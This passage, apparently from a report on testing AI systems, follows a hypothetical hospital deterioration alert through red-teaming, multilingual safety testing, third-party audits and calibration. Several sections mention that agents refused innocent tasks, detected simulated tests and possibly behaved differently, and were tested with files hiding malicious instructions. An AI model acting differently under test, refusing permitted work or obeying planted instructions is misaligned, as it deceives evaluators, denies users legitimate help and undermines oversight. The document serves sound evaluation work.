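| Cases | 40 old records that set off the alert, rewritten with the new codes | 200 stays from last summer's hottest weeks | 30 records from the paediatric ward |
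| What should happen | Scores stay the same | Nurses can answer all the alerts | The alert gives no score |
| What happened | 14 of the 40 no longer set it off, with no warning on screen | It flagged 62 patients, nearly three times the usual share, and 6 of them deteriorated | It scored every child. Healthy toddlers set it off, but a baby with a dangerously slow pulse of 70 did not |
| Severity | Critical | Serious | Critical |
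| Cause | The alert treats a test with an unknown code as one nobody ordered | It learned from few very old patients and reads a fast pulse as danger | The software never checks the patient's age |
| Fix | Add the new codes, and show a dash if another unknown code arrives | Add staff on hot days, or suspend the alert | Block scores for anyone under 18 |

The company had warned in its document against using the alert for children, but the software still scored them. Handling the heat wave requires changing the hospital's staffing as much as the formula.

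After each fix, the team reruns the cases that failed. It also runs new cases of the same kind, to check that the fix works beyond the original records, and some ordinary cases, to check that it hasn't broken anything else. Here, the fix has made the alert show a dash for one ordinary patient in five, because Hospital B uses a local code for a routine blood test. The company adds that code too, and the team tests again.

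Finally, the team lists the cases it did not test, including patients on dialysis, pregnant patients and a failure of the records system. The director can then keep the alert off the dialysis ward until someone has tested it there.

In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024) list questions that cover many of these steps. They also ask how much risk is acceptable, what blind spots the team's membership creates, and who is in charge of each fix. They want reports to name any significant risks the team knowingly left untested.

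### Accidents and attackers

Security red-teaming assumes an attacker who means harm. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran such an exercise in 2026, in which more than 80 people from 14 Asian countries tried to extract protected data from simulated apps.

Nobody at Hospital B is trying to fool the alert. A fault triggered by accident, for example by a laboratory machine, does harm roughly in proportion to how often the conditions for it arise, so a hospital can reasonably leave a rare, mild fault alone. Leaving a rare security hole open would be risky, because an attacker who finds it will keep using it, and a single remaining hole can be as bad as ten.

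The two kinds of testing can still reveal the same weakness. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) reports that the apps tended to leak data more quickly in languages their makers had not tuned them for.

### What 300 cases without a failure show

Suppose the alert handles 300 cases correctly, and the cases were drawn at random from last year's patients. If the alert failed on 1% of all that year's patients, the probability of getting all 300 right would be 0.99^300, or about 4.9%. A higher failure rate would make a clean result even less likely, so the hospital can say with 95% confidence that the alert would have failed on less than about 1% of last year's patients. As a rule of thumb, after n random cases with no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n.

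If the team picked the 300 cases by hand, finding no failures can't be used to estimate the failure rate, because the calculation assumes random selection. Suppose the alert fails on every dialysis patient, dialysis patients make up 5% of admissions, and the team didn't think to include any. The team could find no failures even though the true rate is at least 5%.

Even with a random sample, the hospital has to sample from the right population. Only 2% of patients at Hospital B deteriorate, so an alert that missed half of them would fail on 1% of all patients. If the hospital checked 300 random patients and found no misses, it could therefore only just rule out an alert that misses half the patients it should catch. To show that the alert misses fewer than 1% of deteriorating patients, the hospital would need to test it on 300 such patients with no misses, which would take about 15,000 admissions.

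Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, apply similar reasoning to the "attack success rates" that red teams publish for language models. They argue that comparing these rates is meaningful only if each rate is an estimate for a defined population of attacks, with a clear definition of success. For example, a study that tries each attack many times and counts the best result will report a higher rate than a study that tries each attack once, even if the models are equally safe.

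The methods work well in sequence. Once the red team has found the laboratory fault, the engineer can count the patients tested on that machine and sample their records to estimate how many alerts the hospital would lose.

### Tests in other languages and cultures

Much of the testing of language models for bias has focused on North America and Western Europe. Singapore's first red-teaming challenge, in late 2024, tested four models on the stereotypes of nine Asian countries. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) describes four stages: defining the risks, designing the challenge, judging the responses and analysing the results.

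The 54 participants were mostly experts in language and culture rather than AI. They first listed the prejudices common in their own countries, such as caste in India and attitudes to age in Vietnam. They then spent half a day looking for biased answers, in English and in a regional language. The organisers told them to write as ordinary users would, without tricks. Questions that framed a prejudice positively, such as which South Korean province has the prettiest people, worked particularly well.

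Participants flagged 2,209 responses, and trained annotators accepted 1,335 of them (60%) as biased. In a later online round with 308 people, annotators accepted 1,887 of 3,104 flagged responses (61%). These percentages measure how often annotators agreed with participants, not how often the models gave biased answers.

In the in-person round, participants needed only one prompt for 86% of the accepted cases, but the scoring gave three points for a success with one prompt and one point for a success with three. Regional languages accounted for 69% of the accepted cases, which may reflect weaker safeguards, but IMDA acknowledges that participants' language skills also played a part. The results can't be used to rank the models because participants tried different prompts on each one. The challenge did show that culturally informed people could quickly find many biased answers without attacking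 the system.

An international network of AI safety institutes tested two models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, with the same prompts in ten languages, which made the results easier to compare. The institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts covering privacy, crime, intellectual property and attempts to get around safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that, on average, human annotators found 85.1% of one model's responses acceptable and 73.7% of the other's.

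Results in other languages were generally slightly worse than in English, except on privacy, where the English results were worse. All were within about 10 to 15 percentage points of the English results. Safeguards against manipulation were weakest, with only about half the responses acceptable in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili for at least one model.

These rates, mostly from a single run, apply to a chosen set of prompts and not to what people in Nairobi or Tokyo actually type. Translation can also change what a prompt tests. The Canadian team translated prompts into Hong Kong Cantonese but judged the answers by Canadian law and the culture of Hong Kong immigrants in Canada, which made some prompts invalid.

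The network next tested agents, using simulated tools. In *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), two models each attempted 156 tasks per language in nine languages. Some tasks asked for help with fraud, while others were innocent but risked exposing private data or included a file with a hidden malicious instruction. The models passed about 46% and 23% of tasks on average.

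Failures included refusals of innocent tasks and some technical breakdowns, so a failure did not always mean that an agent had done harm. With only 156 tasks, a difference of two percentage points between languages is about three tasks. Only one of the two models did better in English than in other languages. Some agents detected that they were in a simulation, and a model may behave differently when it detects a test.

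### Guidance for testing military systems

Armed forces have to prepare for conditions they can't collect data from, such as a war that hasn't happened. The US Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024) requires testers to keep an independent set of test data that they never share with the developer and that contains no cases from the developer's own data. The set has to represent expected operations, allow for faulty inputs and include out-of-distribution cases. The manual also suggests measuring how much the test data differ from the training data, which would show if a test was too easy. It focuses on models trained on labelled examples, as the hospital alert was, and excludes generative AI until testing methods mature.

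A guidebook from the Department of Defense (2025) explains why ordinary test plans can miss the worst failures. Engineers usually test a machine at selected points and assume it behaves similarly in between. If an alert works for patients with pulses of 90 and 110, they expect it to work at 100. Learned models can break this assumption, because a small change in the input sometimes causes a large change in the output. The guidebook therefore suggests designed tests to measure average performance and red-teaming to find the worst cases, using the result of each test to help choose the next.

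Other defence guidance covers how far to push a system in tests and who should operate it. Defense Acquisition University's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)* calls for tests at least up to the limits of a system's planned use and, for some systems, beyond them. The National Academies' *Test and Evaluation Challenges in Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems* (2023) describes operational tests, in which typical users work with the system in realistic conditions. For Hospital B, that would mean asking ward nurses to work a simulated shift with as many alerts as a heat wave would produce. This guidance recommends methods but does not show that they prevent failures.

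### Letting software write the cases

Software can produce far more cases than a team can. If the alert used ten readings, trying a low, normal and high value for each would give 59,049 combinations, which a computer could run quickly. Other programs start with one case and keep changing it until the system fails. For language models, a second model can write the prompts and a third can judge the answers. Of the 104 research papers that Feffer and colleagues reviewed, 42 used AI in this way, and 20 relied on people alone.

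A program explores only the possibilities someone has given it. It can try every pulse from 30 to 200 and still miss the possibility that the laboratory might change its codes or that children might sleep on an adult ward. A language model asked to suggest unexpected situations might do better, but its suggestions come from what people have written down, which may not include the plans of Hospital B's laboratory. According to the Department of Defense guidebook, the existing tools for automated adversarial testing also all assume that testers have an approved simulator to run them in.

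Judging the results is harder still because nobody knows whether an invented patient would have deteriorated, so the team can't mark the alert right or wrong. It can check for contradictions, such as a score that drops when the patient's oxygen level falls and nothing else changes. A clinician should also remove combinations of values that no living patient could have.

AI judges also make mistakes. In the multilingual exercise, an AI judge disagreed with human annotators on more than 5% of responses in six of the ten languages, and on 18.9% in Japanese. It often accepted answers that opened with a warning but then gave harmful information. In the agent exercise, disagreement ranged from 15% to 41%, depending on the judge and the language. Automation therefore seems most useful for repeating and varying cases that people have already thought of, while people check some of the verdicts.

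### Whether red-teaming is too vague

Feffer and colleagues examined the 104 papers and six red-teaming exercises, including those for GPT-4 and two early versions of Claude. They found no agreement on what red-teaming is for, who should do it, what access testers need or what they should report. Some paid testers with little time kept returning to the harms that were easiest to produce. Only three of the six exercises led to published examples of harmful behaviour. The researchers warned that treating red-teaming as an answer to every risk "verges on security theater".

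Later work makes similar complaints. *Organization Matters* (2025) points to unclear processes and limited collaboration with subject experts. *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) describes unclear methods and disputes over what testers should target. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) objects that testers concentrate on the model and neglect the application around it and the people it affects. In the heat wave, the main problem was that nurses couldn't answer so many alerts, which a test of the alert's formula alone would have missed.

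The best defence of red-teaming comes from the same six cases. Feffer and colleagues found that in every case it revealed harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. They want organisations to structure it better and use it alongside other tests. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) concedes that the practice lacks a coherent theory, but identifies a common aim of covering the full range of harms a system might cause. It favours large public exercises run by third parties. More participants would probably find more faults, though no team can show that it has considered every possible fault.

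The complaint about vagueness is fair, but written expectations, severity grades and a list of untested conditions would resolve much of it. The objection to selectivity is weaker, because red teams find faults by choosing difficult cases. Selectivity becomes a problem when a developer presents an exercise that found no faults as proof that a system is safe.

None of the six exercises led a developer to withhold its model. The developers may have been able to fix the faults, or they may have planned to release their models regardless. Feffer and colleagues suggest that internal teams may have conflicting interests and that outside teams often lack the power to block a release. Their cases also came from public reports, which might omit models that developers quietly abandoned.

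At Hospital B, the director decides before the exercise that the alert will not go live while any critical fault remains. The team finds two, so the director postpones the launch until the company's fixes pass the retest.

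## Who carries out independent testing, and on what terms

If the company pays the outside tester on Hospital B's red team, the tester may hesitate to call a fault critical in the hope of getting more work. If the hospital pays, that pressure eases, but the tester still needs the company's permission to run a copy of the alert.

The company's own engineers could also do the testing. They know the alert best and can fix faults early, but their employer wants to sell the alert. In Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury of the testing organisation Humane Intelligence complains that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". Hospital B, the customer, has the patients the alert is meant for and will be affected by how well it works. But it employs few testing specialists, and managers who have already announced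 a purchase may not want bad news. An outside tester has no stake in the sale but knows less about the system, and relies on others for access, data and usually money.

Even an outsider's result can mislead if the terms of the work are poor.

| Term to settle | How it could go wrong with the alert |
|---|---|
| Who commissions and pays | The company hires five testers and shows the hospital only the kindest report |
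| Who picks the test | The company picks medical wards and leaves out surgical ones |
| What the tester can see | The tester sees only scores, and learns that the alert misses patients but not why |
| Who holds the data | The company sees the test records beforehand and tunes the formula to them |
| Who may publish | The company can block publication, so other hospitals hear only good news |
| Who must respond | The tester reports that the alert scores toddlers, and nobody has to fix it |

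Fathom's *Who Evaluates the Evaluators?* points out that access affects what a tester can attempt. A tester who sees only the outputs can enter invented patients and read their scores, but might never think to add a lactate test. The company's documents would suggest trying it. Logs from the wards would show how often nurses ignored the alert. With the training records, the tester could check whether returning patients had inflated the company's results.

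Wider access creates security risks, which is one reason companies keep such work in-house. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (2025), an in-house audit exposes fewer secrets than an outsourced one but raises more doubts about independence. At Hospital B, the company wants to keep its formula private, and the hospital has to protect its patients' records.

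A test result also isn't assurance until someone draws a formal conclusion from it. *We Already Have a Framework for AI Assurance*, by BABL AI, a firm that sells AI audits, argues that the accounting profession's assurance standard, ISAE 3000, already settles what independence requires.

### Test data that developers never see

NIST's face recognition programme shows how a tester can keep control of the data. For its 2006 evaluation, NIST used "sequestered" photographs that no developer had seen. Developers still send their software to the agency, which runs it on photographs it holds. According to NIST's *FRTE Face In Video Evaluation (FIVE) 2024* (2024), that evaluation was free and open to developers worldwide who signed an agreement and built their software to a common interface.

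The agency also controls how it compares the results. A face recognition algorithm scores how similar two photographs are and treats them as the same person if the score passes a threshold. Setting this threshold involves the same trade-off as setting the alert's cut-off. In NIST's *FRTE Demographics*, the agency sets each algorithm's threshold so that it wrongly matches one in 100,000 pairs of strangers overall. It then counts how often the algorithm fails to match two photographs of the same person.

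Sealed data gradually stops being secret if developers can test on it as often as they like. Suppose the alert's company builds 20 versions that each catch 80% of deteriorating patients but make unrelated mistakes, and tests them all on the same 100 cases. The best version would catch about 87 by luck alone. NIST accepts only one submission from each developer every four months in its main tracks, which makes it slow to find a lucky version this way.

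The programme is large enough to reveal patterns across the industry. A 2019 NIST report covered nearly 200 algorithms from nearly 100 developers, tested on more than 18 million photographs of more than 8 million people. NIST found that most were more accurate for some demographic groups than for others. By February 2023 it had tested more than 300 algorithms on searches through large collections of faces, according to Biometric Update's *Facial recognition algorithms hit new accuracy highs in latest NIST test*. Biometric Update's *Iris ID debuts in NIST FRTE 1:1, ROC impresses with updated algorithm* describes newcomers still joining the programme.

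Buyers also seem to look at these results. Biometric Update's *What are NIST evaluation tests for facial recognition algorithms* reports that many public and private contracts expect or explicitly require a NIST evaluation. A vendor that refuses the test may therefore lose sales, which puts more pressure on vendors than most model cards do.

But a good test score doesn't cover the camera, the lighting or the people who act on a match. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Face Recognition Technology Accuracy and Performance* notes that an algorithm's accuracy can vary with image quality. The Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* describes a grandmother from Tennessee who spent nearly six months in jail after a false match to a bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. It also describes a retailer that federal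 regulators banned from using the technology in its stores for five years, partly because the retailer had not put proper safeguards in place first.

Medical researchers have tried the same approach on a smaller scale. In 2021, Lee, Yanagihara and colleagues published a test of seven programs from five companies for detecting diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They used images from nearly 24,000 American veterans. The programs caught between 51% and 86% of the patients who needed a referral. The published results identified the programs only by letter, so hospitals could not tell which ones performed best.

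The Coalition for Health AI, whose members include hospitals and technology companies, proposed a national network of "assurance labs" in the United States to make such testing routine. The labs would test models on the records of large health systems. Supporters argued that small hospitals can't do this work alone. Critics, including Republican members of Congress, objected that large companies and hospital systems in the coalition could end up judging their smaller competitors. Separate funding and published methods might reduce that conflict. A hospital like Hospital B would still need the local check that Van Calster and colleagues recommend, because a lab's patients might not resemble its own.

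### Singapore's matchmaking

In Singapore, the deployer keeps the data and chooses the test. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of IMDA, connects organisations that use generative AI with firms that test it. Its *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* describes the Global AI Assurance Pilot of 2025, which matched 17 deployers with 16 testing firms. Each application had to be live or about to go live, and the tester could not be the organisation that built or deployed it.

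The firms rarely used standard benchmarks, except to check public-facing applications for harmful content. Most built test cases for each application, and human experts had to help at every stage. AI Verify Foundation's *AIDX x Synapxe* (2025) describes a health case in which the participants concluded that fixed test sets can't capture how people use a real application.

AI Verify Foundation's *Medical Report Summarisation* (2025) describes the case closest to Hospital B's. Changi General Hospital had a language model that summarised colonoscopy and tissue reports and recommended when each patient should return. The consulting company SoftServe tested it on about 100 of the hospital's anonymised reports. Hospital specialists supplied the correct answers, and SoftServe's software compared them with the model's answers on eight facts, such as the number of polyps, and on the final recommendation.

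Sometimes the model got a fact wrong but still made the right recommendation, because different findings can lead to the same recommendation. A test of recommendations alone would have missed those errors. The model also seemed to extract facts more accurately when asked for them one at a time rather than all at once.

The two teams spent about 30 hours on the testing, which would be feasible for a hospital. But even if the 100 reports had been a random sample and the model had made no mistakes, its true error rate could have been as high as 3%. The case study suggests that predicting accuracy in real use would take about 1,000 examples. The hospital also helped design the test and wrote the answer key. It had the right expertise, but an outsider might have chosen harder reports.

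The results are confidential, so nobody outside the two organisations knows how well the model did. The pilot's successor, the Global AI Assurance Sandbox, works the same way. According to AI Verify Foundation's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2025), the testing firm always runs the tests, and neither the foundation nor a regulator sees the results unless the participants ask for that. The foundation makes introductions for free, but the testing firm may charge a fee, which the foundation hoped to partly subsidise. Participants have three months to finish the work and write a case study for publication.

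Confidentiality probably persuades more deployers to take part. It also means other hospitals can copy Changi's method but can't learn whether the product works well. By May 2026 the programme had covered 30 applications, including those from the pilot, according to AI Verify Foundation's *Recap of AI Assurance Exchange, ISE and ATxSummit 2026* (2026). One of the newer ones, also at Changi, was a chatbot that answers junior doctors' questions about clinical guidelines.

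Hospital B's alert wouldn't qualify for the sandbox because it isn't generative AI, but the language model that writes a one-line reason under each alert might qualify.

### Access to frontier models

Outsiders who test the most capable general-purpose models usually depend on the developer's goodwill. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that in December 2025 most evaluators had the same access as any member of the public. A few, including government institutes in Britain and the United States, could test a model early, and some collaborations gave institutes access to the model's written reasoning or internal documents.

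Developers took part voluntarily and could influence when a test happened, what it covered and what the evaluators published. Most tests covered one version of a model at one point in time, although companies often update their systems without inviting evaluators back. Developers' public reports sometimes didn't name the outside evaluators. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Third Party Assessments* (2025), which sets out the practices of leading developers, presents outside assessment as a supplement to those developers' internal work, for use "where appropriate".

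Some reviews went deeper. METR, a non-profit evaluator, reviewed Anthropic's own report on the risk that its models might commit sabotage. OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models, which gave each model a well-informed tester, though one that competes with its developer.

Evaluators may have good reasons to keep some details private. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) advises outside testers that keeping questions or answers secret lowers the risk that a model has already trained on them. The Canadian AI Safety Institute's *What information should AI evaluators share?* recommends that reports state the test's purpose and the contexts to which its results apply, which evaluators can do without revealing the questions.

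### Grading the depth of an audit

Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" to show how much time and access outside auditors had, since "audited" could mean either a week with a chatbot or a year inside the company.

| Level | Typical length | Access | What the audit can address |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, plus some internal information | Some honest errors about that system |
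| 2, moderate | Months | Some of the system's workings, extensive documents, staff interviews | Errors in the system and in wider company practices |
| 3, high | Years | Full technical access, and authority to examine any concern | Subtler errors, and some deliberate deception |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything relevant about systems, hardware and governance | Active attempts to deceive the auditors |

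Brundage and colleagues recommend the first level for frontier AI generally and the second as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The upper two aren't yet feasible. The Decoder's *Former OpenAI policy chief launches institute for independent AI safety audits* describes the first level as roughly current practice, but they call it the peak of current practice, which fits better with their finding that most evaluators have only public access.

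The proposal tries to prevent auditors from checking the wrong system. An audit of a company's best-known model might miss a riskier one that the company uses internally. A model might also pass a test and then behave differently after someone changes its instructions or filters. Brundage and colleagues therefore want each conclusion to list the conditions under which it holds, and to expire when those conditions change. For the alert, the conditions would include the model version, the cut-off and the laboratory's codes.

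An in-depth audit doesn't help much if the auditor wants to please the client. Brundage and colleagues point to the accounting scandals at Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors earn most of their revenue from a few large clients. They want disclosure of auditors' financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor, and waiting periods before people move between auditing and the industry. Under their proposal, companies could correct factual errors in a draft report but not influence its conclusions, and another body would audit the auditors.

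Payment is the hardest part to fix. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* calls philanthropic money too unpredictable and proposes that frontier developers pay into a common fund. That would make each assessor less financially dependent on the developer it assesses. But under the plan, the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' own industry body, would convene the founding members, so the fund's independence would depend on who chose the assessors.

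The Decoder reports that AVERI, the non-profit institute Miles Brundage founded to promote independent AI audits, has accepted donations from employees of leading AI companies. Brundage explains in *The Launch of AVERI* that the institute doesn't mainly intend to carry out audits itself. Many contributors to the proposal work for organisations that test or insure AI and could gain from more auditing, although that doesn't make their criticism of current practice wrong. They also welcome the AI Evaluator Forum, a new body for organisations in the field, as an early step towards common standards.

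### A prototype for ordinary organisations

In *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) designed an assessment process for systems more like the alert. The assessor first identifies the people responsible for the system, from leaders to end users, and interviews them about each stage of its life. The assessor also collects data, code and documents, then uses a grid to grade how the team worked separately from what resulted.

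One part of the grid covers whether a model's performance carries over to the place where people will use it, which is the question that matters most to Hospital B.

| Grade | What the team did | How the model performs in real conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Lagging | Did not consider the question | Poorly |
| Basic | Used held-back data, without connecting the results to real conditions | Fails in some important conditions that are likely to occur |
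| Intermediate | Used data or simulations that reasonably approximate real variation | Fails in some important conditions that could plausibly occur |
| Industry-leading | Used data or simulations that closely approximate real variation | Well |

The company's test on held-back patients from Hospital A would earn a "basic" for process. A good silent run at Hospital B could raise the grade, at least for that hospital. The scale gives no figures to separate "reasonably" from "closely", or "likely" from "plausibly", so two assessors could disagree about the same evidence. Some of the six experts the researchers interviewed expected inconsistent judgments between assessors.

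The final report gives the whole system one of four grades. The lowest is "inadequate access to perform the evaluation", which is useful because a company that withholds evidence gets a bad result instead of no result. The other three range from falling short of baseline expectations to meeting best practice.

Kim and colleagues tried the process on two systems. One tagged business documents at a large private firm, which had already abandoned it. The other was meant to help a public agency allocate housing assistance and was still in testing. Eleven interviews revealed some serious problems, including one that an accuracy test would not have found. Managers had pushed for the document tool to show that the business was doing something with AI, and one designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for".

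But the researchers didn't collect either system's data, performance results or documentation. The pilots therefore tested the interviews but not the grades for how well a model works, including those in the right-hand column above. They also covered past decisions, so they can't show whether an assessment would have changed one. Kim and colleagues describe the evidence as exploratory and suggest comparing teams that use the process with teams that don't.

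Getting organisations to take part may be difficult. One expert could not "fathom any organization that I worked with" submitting to outside assurance, because internal teams know the business better. Kim and colleagues suggest starting assurance early, when problems are cheaper to fix. PricewaterhouseCoopers, which tested two banks' applications in Singapore's pilot, sponsors the university centre that helped fund the research.

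### When European law requires an outsider

Under Article 43 of the EU's AI Act, developers of most systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses, including those for lending and social benefits, can carry out the required "conformity assessment" themselves. The Act requires an outside body mainly for some biometric systems, and for AI in products whose own safety laws already call for one. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) overstates the requirement when it reports that the Act requires an external assessment for high-risk uses such as lending, social benefits and medical care.

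Many medical devices are in that last group, so a company selling the alert in Europe would probably need an outside assessment under device law. The assessor would examine the company's evidence and quality controls but wouldn't normally test the alert on Hospital B's patients.

Under the EU's voluntary code of practice, developers of general-purpose models that could pose systemic risks should give external evaluators free access, according to Fortune. But a developer can go ahead without an outside evaluator if it has looked for a qualified one and found none, so a shortage of testers weakens the commitment.

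### What Hospital B can get

Qualified testers are still scarce. AI Verify Foundation's *AI Tester Accreditation Programme* describes their supply as "nascent". The programme checks testing firms' technical skills, finances and track record, charges no fee and accredits them for 12 months. The foundation has announced the first accredited firms. Accreditation shows that a firm can do a defined kind of test, but it doesn't guarantee that the systems the firm tests are safe, or cover later changes to them.

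A hospital might also see a certificate for ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI. ITWeb's *BSI becomes first certification body accredited by UKAS, RvA* (2025) reports that Britain's national accreditation service approved its first certifier for the standard only in November 2025. The certificate covers how a company manages its AI, so a company could hold one and still sell an alert that fails at Hospital B.

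Prices for independent testing are hard to find, and participants in Singapore's pilot complained about its cost and complexity. They also wanted standards that would help two testers reach the same result for the same system, according to AI Verify Foundation's *What's next?*. Until such standards exist, a hospital can't be sure that paying more will get it a better assessment.

Hospital B can't afford a long audit, but it already has the most useful material for a test, its own patient records, which the company has never seen. The director builds a small independent test around the silent run. Before the hospital compares scores with outcomes, the company supplies a locked copy of the repaired alert and agrees in writing what result would count as a failure. A statistician from a nearby university does the analysis for a fixed fee, whatever the result.

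A doctor from another hospital checks the outcomes without seeing the alert's scores. The doctor reads the notes of the 100 patients recorded as having deteriorated and of 200 others chosen at random, which takes 50 hours at ten minutes each. Even if the doctor finds no missed cases among the 200, up to 1.5% of all patients with no recorded deterioration could still have deteriorated. That is large compared with the recorded rate of 2%, so the statistician can report only the share of recorded cases that the alert caught.

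The contract gives the company ten working days to respond to any critical fault, during which the alert stays off. It also requires the company to submit each new version for the repeat tests that the director has planned. The company accepts these terms but wants to keep the results secret. After some argument, it agrees that Hospital B may share them with any other hospital that asks.

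## Calculating and displaying confidence and caveats

Hospital B's silent run covers 5,000 patients over about six months. The alert gives each patient a percentage risk, and the doctor from the other hospital checks the outcomes. The statistician can then test whether patients given a 20% risk deteriorate about 20% of the time. The hospital also has to decide which of these figures to show to nurses and which to the director.

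### Where a confidence figure comes from

The alert's formula produces a raw score s, which can be any number, and a standard function turns it into a probability: p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)). A raw score of 0 becomes 50%, and a score of 2 becomes 88%. Training pushes these percentages towards the rates in Hospital A's records, but the function would produce percentages that look just as plausible from a bad formula.

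If the percentages are too extreme, the developer can divide every raw score by a constant before converting it. Dividing by 2 turns the 88% into 73%. In this method, called *temperature scaling*, the developer chooses the constant that best fits held-back patient data. Like the correction for a new outcome rate, it leaves the patients in the same order of risk.

Developers can also train several models and compare their estimates. Suppose the company trains five versions of the formula from different random starting points. They estimate the risk at 55%, 58%, 60%, 62% and 65% for one patient, and at 20%, 40%, 60%, 85% and 95% for another. The average is 60% both times, but the wide spread for the second patient is a reason to trust that average less. Even close agreement is limited evidence that an estimate is accurate, because all five versions were trained on the same records. If those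 records mislabel frail patients who died on the ward, all five will probably underestimate the risk for such patients.

Developers can estimate a language model's confidence in a few more ways. The model calculates a probability for each possible next word, but this mostly reflects how likely the wording is, and a true statement can be worded in many ways. A developer can also ask the same question ten times and count how often the answers agree, though a model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it every time. The developer can also ask the model how sure it is. A reply such as "90% sure" is also generated text, and the developer can only tell whether the figure is reliable by checking the model's answers against correct ones.

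### Calibration error

Suppose the company checks the alert's percentages on 1,000 patients from an unusually sick ward, grouping them by the risk it gave them.

| Stated risk | Patients | Deteriorated | Actual rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 700 | 35 | 5% | 0 points |
| 30% | 100 | 20 | 20% | 10 points |
| 60% | 200 | 90 | 45% | 15 points |

The usual summary, *expected calibration error*, averages the gaps and gives larger groups more weight:

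calibration error = sum over groups of (n/N) × |actual rate − stated risk|

Here n is the number of patients in a group and N is the total number of patients. The formula gives 0.7 × 0 + 0.1 × 10 + 0.2 × 15, or 4 points. But the alert is off by 15 points for the patients with the highest predicted risk, who matter most to the nurses.

A small group can also show a gap this large by chance. If the last group had only 20 patients and nine deteriorated, the gap would again be 15 points, but even with a perfectly calibrated alert, nine or fewer would deteriorate about one time in eight. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) warn in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* that the result also depends on how the tester divides cases into groups, especially in small tests.

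Good calibration alone doesn't make an alert useful. At Hospital B, a program that gave every patient a 2% risk would have a calibration error of about zero but would never help a nurse choose between two patients. The statistician therefore also needs to report how well the alert separates patients who have the event from those who don't. The Brier score, which averages the squared difference between each prediction and the outcome, reflects both calibration and this separation, but it can be uninformative for rare events. A perfect score is 0. Giving every patient a 2% risk would score 0.0196 and giving every patient a 0% risk would score 0.0200, so both programs would look excellent even though neither can tell patients apart.

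### Calibration under new conditions

A model can lose its calibration when its inputs change. In the classic study of this problem, *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested several methods of estimating uncertainty on images, text and records of ad clicks. They distorted the images in 80 ways, from mild to severe. Calibration got worse with every method as the distortion increased, and good calibration on familiar data usually didn't carry over. Temperature scaling worked well on familiar images but poorly on heavily distorted ones, and on the ad data it did worse under shift than no correction. Ensembles of models did best under shift, and five models gave most of the benefit.

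Newer image models seem to be better calibrated. Roschewitz and colleagues trained 420 models for eight tasks, including reading mammograms and chest X-rays, and tested them under real changes such as a different scanner. Models adapted from large pre-trained ones were better calibrated than models trained from scratch, and combining several models gave the best results overall. *Beyond Overconfidence* (2025) found that current models tend to be underconfident on familiar images and only slightly overconfident on unfamiliar ones, whereas older models became much more overconfident on unfamiliar images.

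Satellite images are a counterexample. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) tested 16 pre-trained models on satellite images with and without simulated cloud. On two of the datasets, calibration error on clear images averaged about 2 points, both for general-purpose models and for those pre-trained on satellite or aerial images. Under cloud, it rose to 25 points for the general-purpose models and 44 for the specialised ones. One correction roughly halved the error under severe cloud but tripled it on clear images. Roschewitz and colleagues also found that improving calibration on shifted data often worsened it on familiar data.

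These studies show that the company can't rely on a calibration test at Hospital A to establish whether the alert's percentages would be accurate at Hospital B, however modern its methods are. Because the studies used mostly images, they can't show how inaccurate the percentages would be there.

### Conformal prediction

*Conformal prediction* gives a set of possible outcomes that should contain the true one with a chosen frequency, such as 90%. It can be added to any model. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and Justified Confidence* (2023) summarises the steps as the computer scientist Aaron Roth explained them at a workshop. For the alert, the steps would be as follows.

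1. Take 99 past patients whose outcomes the hospital knows and whose records played no part in training.
2. Give each patient an error score: 1 minus the probability the alert gave to what actually happened. A patient with a 20% risk scores 0.8 if they deteriorated and 0.2 if they stayed well.
3. Sort the scores from smallest to largest and take the 90th as the cut-off, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. Suppose it is 0.7.
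4. For a new patient, calculate the error score that each outcome would have, and keep every outcome that scores 0.7 or less.

For a new patient with a 10% risk, "stays well" scores 0.1 and "deteriorates" scores 0.9, so the set contains only "stays well". For a patient with a 60% risk, the scores are 0.6 and 0.4, so both outcomes stay in the set and the nurse can see that the alert can't rule out either.

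The method works if the new patient comes from the same population as the other 99, because the new score is then equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It has a 90% chance of ranking in the first 90, which means that it falls at or below the cut-off and the set contains the true outcome. This holds even if the alert's percentages are inaccurate, though a poor model produces more sets that contain both outcomes.

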